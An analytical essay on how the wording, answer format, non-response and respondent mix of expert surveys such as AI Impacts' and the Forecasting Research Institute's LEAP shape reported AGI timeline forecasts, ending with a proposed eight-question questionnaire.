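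AI Impacts tested the effect of wording in its 2023 survey by giving different questions to randomly chosen respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compares two questions about when machines will overtake people at everything. One group gave dates for HLMI, which covers every *task*. Another group gave dates for machines that could outdo human workers in every *occupation*, which AI Impacts calls the full automation of labour. The table gives the year by which each event had a 50% chance, including the results of earlier surveys:

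| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to doing so. A 69-year gap between the two milestones makes little sense.

The difference between "task" and "occupation" may not explain the whole gap. People in the occupation group first gave dates for four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. This may have made them think about the hardest cases. AI Impacts also told only the task group to assume that no major disruption would hold back science.

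Specialists can misread such questions too. Sarma and colleagues say the occupation question requires economic deployment as well as capability, but AI Impacts had told both groups to think about feasibility, not adoption.

A second experiment changed only the form of the answer. Half the respondents gave the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible in 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% date was 17 years away (about 2040) for those who gave years and 34 years away (about 2057) for those who gave probabilities. The well-known date of 2047 combines the two groups, so it depends partly on AI Impacts' decision to make them the same size.

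Survey results also depend on how the answers are processed. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting and combining the respondents' curves both involve judgement. For example, AI Impacts had to turn "never" into a number. In 2022 it used the latest year that any other respondent had given, and in 2023 it used 100 million years, though it found that the exact number did not affect the 2023 results.

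These problems affect estimates of the date more than estimates of how it has changed. Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. Researchers therefore probably expected an earlier date in 2023 than in 2022, although it is unclear which date.

AAAI published the results of only one version of its scaling question, so nobody knows how much another wording would have changed the 76% figure. Better wording alone would not produce agreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people who have similar training, work in the same organisation and see the same data often reach very different conclusions about AGI.

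### How a share of votes became a probability

In the first LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked experts what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The institute then announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question had asked for a percentage of panelists.

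An expert's probability of rapid progress can differ from her forecast of the share of the panel that will choose "rapid". Suppose she sees a 20% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. Another expert might think rapid progress impossible but expect a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid" out of enthusiasm. He would answer 25%, almost the same as her, although his probability is zero.

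From 14 November, Bouchard (2025) raised this and several other objections to the question in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*. By 2 December, the institute had changed its report to say that the average expert thought 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, defended the question itself on the grounds that people may not agree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and asking about the panel's vote lets the institute reward accurate forecasts. That is an advantage, but the institute still has no direct measure of how likely its experts thought rapid progress was.

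Bouchard first objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots that could load a dishwasher. There was no scenario with less progress, and calling this one "slow" may have encouraged people to expect more. Murphy replied that anyone who expected less could choose "slow" as the best match. He added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened, which suggests that respondents disagreed about the present as well as the future.

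The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its spring 2026 survey contains a smaller inconsistency. The main text defines AGI by comparison with professionals at the 90th percentile, but a footnote describes a system that beats "the top human performance" on most non-physical work. Quoting the footnote beside the panel's median date of 2050 would suggest that the experts had forecast a harder milestone than they did.

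### Who answers

AI Impacts did more than most organisers to address non-response. In 2023 it looked for everyone who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year, and found working email addresses for 18,459 people. Of these, 2,778 (15%) replied. It paid respondents $50 each, because payment had substantially raised the response rate in a trial, and sent at least four reminders. In the invitation, it described the subject only as the future of AI progress, to make it harder for people to decide whether to take part based on their opinions.

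The researchers then looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who replied and 589 who did not. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

Several researchers criticised the survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them reflected the viewpoint of people who fear that AI will destroy humanity, and objected that some required respondents to assume that HLMI would be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders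 linked to effective altruism.

Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation, as she usually does with requests for extra work from strangers. She guessed that the people who replied would be more junior. Citation figures partly support her guess, but AI Impacts found no significant connection between respondents' citation counts and the dates they gave for HLMI. Mitchell also noted that the six venues did not include the main AI ethics conferences. People who published only at those conferences were never invited, so payments and reminders cannot correct for their absence.

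Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered the critics in an FAQ that AI Impacts published on 31 October 2025. She argued that a 15% response rate is normal or high for a survey of this size, and that few people can have left in protest, because 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for all respondents, so that result cannot be due to large numbers of replies from people with a strong interest in the danger.

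AI Impacts has less evidence on why people refuse to take part. In 2024 it gave non-respondents a link where they could explain, but only 12 of tens of thousands did. Two of them gave reasons related to their opinions, such as not wanting to draw attention to long-term risks. Grace accepts that some bias probably remains, and suggests paying a few people much more than $50 to see whether their answers differ.

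Her defence is convincing on extinction, but it does not necessarily apply to opinions about scaling. Industry researchers were the most underrepresented of the groups AI Impacts measured, and they are also the most likely to work on large models.

### A margin of error that includes the people who did not reply

The usual margin of error covers only the luck of drawing a random sample. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error in Election Polls*, propose a measure that also covers non-response. It is the square root of the largest possible mean squared error, which combines both kinds of error:

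mean squared error = sampling variance + bias²

Suppose a survey invites 3,000 researchers and 450 (15%) reply, of whom 76% doubt that scaling is enough. With no information about the other 85%, the share of all 3,000 who have doubts could be anywhere from 11.4%, if none of the non-respondents do, to 96.4%, if all of them do. To narrow this range, the organisers have to assume something about the people who did not reply.

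The organisers might assume that the share of doubters among non-respondents is within 15 percentage points of the share among respondents. The bias could then be as large as 0.85 × 15, or 12.75 points. The standard deviation from sampling is about 2 points, so the total error would be √(2² + 12.75²), or about 12.9 points, almost all of it from non-response. Inviting ten times as many people at the same response rate would reduce the total only to about 12.8 points.

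A larger survey is not necessarily better. Dominitz and Manski show that the total error exceeds the sampling error whenever the organisers do not fully know how non-response works. Organisers of surveys of AI researchers never fully know this.

### The mix of academics and company researchers

A survey's result can also change when nobody changes their mind, because the mix of respondents can differ. Suppose that 80% of academics and 50% of corporate researchers doubt that scaling will be enough for AGI. Overall doubt would be 70% in a sample with two academics for every corporate researcher, and 60% with the reverse ratio. If the first survey took place in 2025 and the second in 2026, doubt would seem to have fallen by 10 percentage points in a year.

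Organisers can correct for this by giving more weight to the smaller group, but first they must decide what the right mix is. They can't determine that by statistics alone, because it depends on who counts as an expert. They might count everyone who publishes on AI, which favours academics, or only people who have helped to train a leading model, which favours a few companies. Publishing separate figures for each group is simpler, but AAAI did not do this.

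The size of the imbalance also matters. If 30% of AI Impacts' non-respondents had worked in industry, a ratio of 61% would mean that about 18% of its respondents had. With the invented levels of doubt above, about 75% of respondents and 71% of non-respondents would have doubts. The gap is four points, so even a large shortage of company researchers distorts the total only modestly, unless they disagree with other researchers much more than in this example.

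AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences to its 2022 survey and from six venues to its 2023 survey. To check whether this change explained the earlier dates forecast in 2023, it looked separately at the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at the two original conferences. Their opinions were very similar to everyone else's, so the new venues probably did not cause the shift.

### How quickly a result goes out of date

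AAAI asked about "current AI approaches", a phrase whose meaning changes each year. When AAAI's panel started in 2024, LLMs typically answered straight away. During the panel's work, companies began to sell models that reason at length before answering, and by autumn 2026 teams of thousands of AI agents were working on mathematical problems. A person who doubted current approaches in 2024 may never have considered either development.

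Even if a later survey repeated the question word for word, a change in the answers would be hard to interpret. If the share of respondents expressing doubt fell to 50% in 2027, some might have become more optimistic about the methods of 2024, while others might have been judging better methods.

Journalists still use the old figure. On 12 October 2026, Voss (2026) cited the 76% as evidence of current scepticism in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*. Voss gives the survey's date but does not mention how much the approaches had changed since, and also relies on a January 2026 forecast, a December 2025 prediction and a 2024 remark by the AI researcher François Chollet. Readers could easily conclude that experts had recently turned against LLMs, although OpenAI had used AI to solve the Navier–Stokes problem only a month earlier.

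Slow publication adds to the delay. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 AI Impacts survey as the most recent large one, because AI Impacts had not yet published the results of its next survey. Sarma and colleagues warn that even annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms society in the late 2020s.

More frequent surveys are difficult because experts will not answer long questionnaires every month without pay, and small samples are noisy. A monthly poll of 100 randomly chosen researchers would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so most apparent month-to-month changes would be due to chance.

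### Asking new people or the same people again

Most surveys of AI researchers are cross-sections, which sample a new group of people each time, rather than panels, which question the same people again. The two methods gave conflicting results in 2019, when *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed a new group of researchers and also contacted people who had answered the 2016 AI Impacts survey.

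The new respondents, as a group, gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. Zhang and colleagues found no significant change from the 2016 survey, where that date was 2058. But among people who answered both surveys, the date moved from 2062 to 2076. A reader who compared only the 2016 group with the new one would have concluded that opinion was stable and missed this 14-year shift.

It is hard to tell which result better represents the field. Younger and more optimistic researchers may have joined the field and offset the growing caution of the older ones. The people who agreed to answer a second time may also have been unusual. The wording may have contributed too, because the new group forecast "human-level" machine intelligence and the old one "high-level" machine intelligence. The 2016 forecast is itself uncertain, since AI Impacts' later paper gives it as 2061, not 2058.

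In LEAP, a later and larger example, experts and superforecasters repeatedly rated AI's importance on a scale from 1 to 10. Over nine months, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer. Of those who moved further, about 40 went up and about 29 went down. These changes largely cancelled out in the average, and a cross-sectional survey would have missed them.

A different summary of the same forecasts makes the change look much larger. Each panelist divided their probability among the levels of the scale, and the institute also recorded which level each person thought most likely. The share of experts who chose the level of electricity, a "technology of the century", rose from 38% to 53%. The two summaries are consistent because someone who moves from 49% to 51% on one level has hardly changed their mind but can still be counted under a different level.

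Panels also measure change more precisely. If people's first and second answers have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the estimated change is one-fifth (1 − 0.8) of what it would be with two separate samples of the same size. Each separate sample would need five times as many people to match the panel's precision.

A panel surveyed repeatedly becomes less typical of the field over time. Some people drop out, and those who stay spend hours thinking about AI forecasts, which may change their opinions. A panel recruited in 2025 also won't include anyone who entered the field in 2027. To check for these effects, organisers can follow one group and add a small new sample each time for comparison.

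### Why people cannot choose between LLMs and decentralised systems

An AGI could consist of many agents that all run on LLMs, so the simplest survey question, whether AGI will come from scaled-up LLMs or from decentralised systems, would produce almost useless answers.

Suppose a researcher assumes that AGI will arrive. She gives a 60% chance that it will be made mainly of LLMs and a 70% chance that it will consist of many agents. The two add up to 130%, so at least 30% must belong to both:

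P(LLMs and many agents) ≥ 60% + 70% − 100% = 30%

The overlap cannot exceed 60% either, because that is her whole probability for LLMs. The two extremes describe very different beliefs:

| The first AGI | If the overlap is 30% | If the overlap is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs, many agents | 30% | 60% |
| LLMs, one agent | 30% | 0% |
| Another method, many agents | 40% | 10% |
| Another method, one agent | 0% | 30% |

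Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 70% chance that AGI will be decentralised and a 60% chance that it will be made mainly of LLMs. These outcomes can overlap, so she might think the most likely AGI is a group of LLM agents, or a group of agents that do not run mainly on LLMs. If a survey made her choose one route, she would probably pick "decentralised systems" either way, because 70% is more than 60%. If 100 researchers shared her views, the survey would report that 100% of experts favoured decentralised systems over LLMs, although all of them thought that AGI would probably be made of LLMs.

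An expert who expects AGI to come from a group of agents may not expect it to be decentralised, because many agents can work under one controller. Suppose she sees a 70% chance that AGI will come from a group of agents, and a 30% chance that such a group would have no controller. Her probability for a decentralised AGI is then 70% × 30%, or 21%.

### Questions that would separate the issues

A short questionnaire could avoid most of these problems. It would start with two definitions. *AGI* would mean one or more AI systems that together can do at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, as well as a skilled professional could in 2025. People could set its goals but do none of the work. An *LLM* would mean a neural network first trained to predict text, including any later training, memory or tools. Respondents would then answer eight questions:

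1. *Date.* What is the chance that AGI will exist by the end of 2030, 2040 and 2100?
2. *Parts.* Assume here and below that AGI will exist by 2100, and think of the first one. What is the chance that LLMs will do most of its work?
3. *Organisation.* What is the chance that it will need many agents, so that none of them would be AGI alone, even with the whole group's computing power?
4. *Overlap.* What is the chance that LLMs will do most of its work *and* that it will need many agents?
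5. *Control.* If it needs many agents, what is the chance that no single agent, program or person will direct the others?
6. *Ownership.* What is the chance that one organisation will own all its essential parts?
7. *Method.* What is the chance that methods published before 1 January 2027 would be enough to build it, given more computing power and data?
8. *Other researchers.* What average answers will the other respondents give to the questions on parts, organisation and method?

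The definition of AGI sets no limit on price and does not require a single product, so it does not favour one large model over a network. The condition about computing power in the third question excludes groups whose only advantage is finishing sooner. The question on overlap also allows software to alert anyone whose answer is impossible given their previous two. In 2023, AI Impacts had to discard 555 answers because they gave lower probabilities for later years.

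The last question measures second-order beliefs, or what respondents think their colleagues believe. In 2022, NLP researchers overestimated their colleagues' agreement about scaling by 30 percentage points. To avoid repeating LEAP's mistake, organisers would have to report these answers as guesses about colleagues. They could also pay respondents for accuracy on this question as soon as the survey closed, because they would then know the true averages. For the other questions, they might have to wait decades.

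In each new round, the organisers would keep the date in the seventh question and add a second version with a later date. A change in answers to the original version would then reflect a change of opinion about the same set of methods, and the gap between answers to the two versions would show how much respondents thought newer methods had helped. Half the respondents could answer the first question in years instead of probabilities, so that the organisers could measure how the answer format affected responses.

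The wording would still need testing. AI Impacts finds misunderstandings by asking volunteers to think aloud as they answer its draft questions. Respondents could easily interpret "most of its work" differently, for instance, if an LLM writes a proof and a symbolic program checks it. Company researchers might also find it hard to consider only published methods, because they know about others that their employers keep secret.
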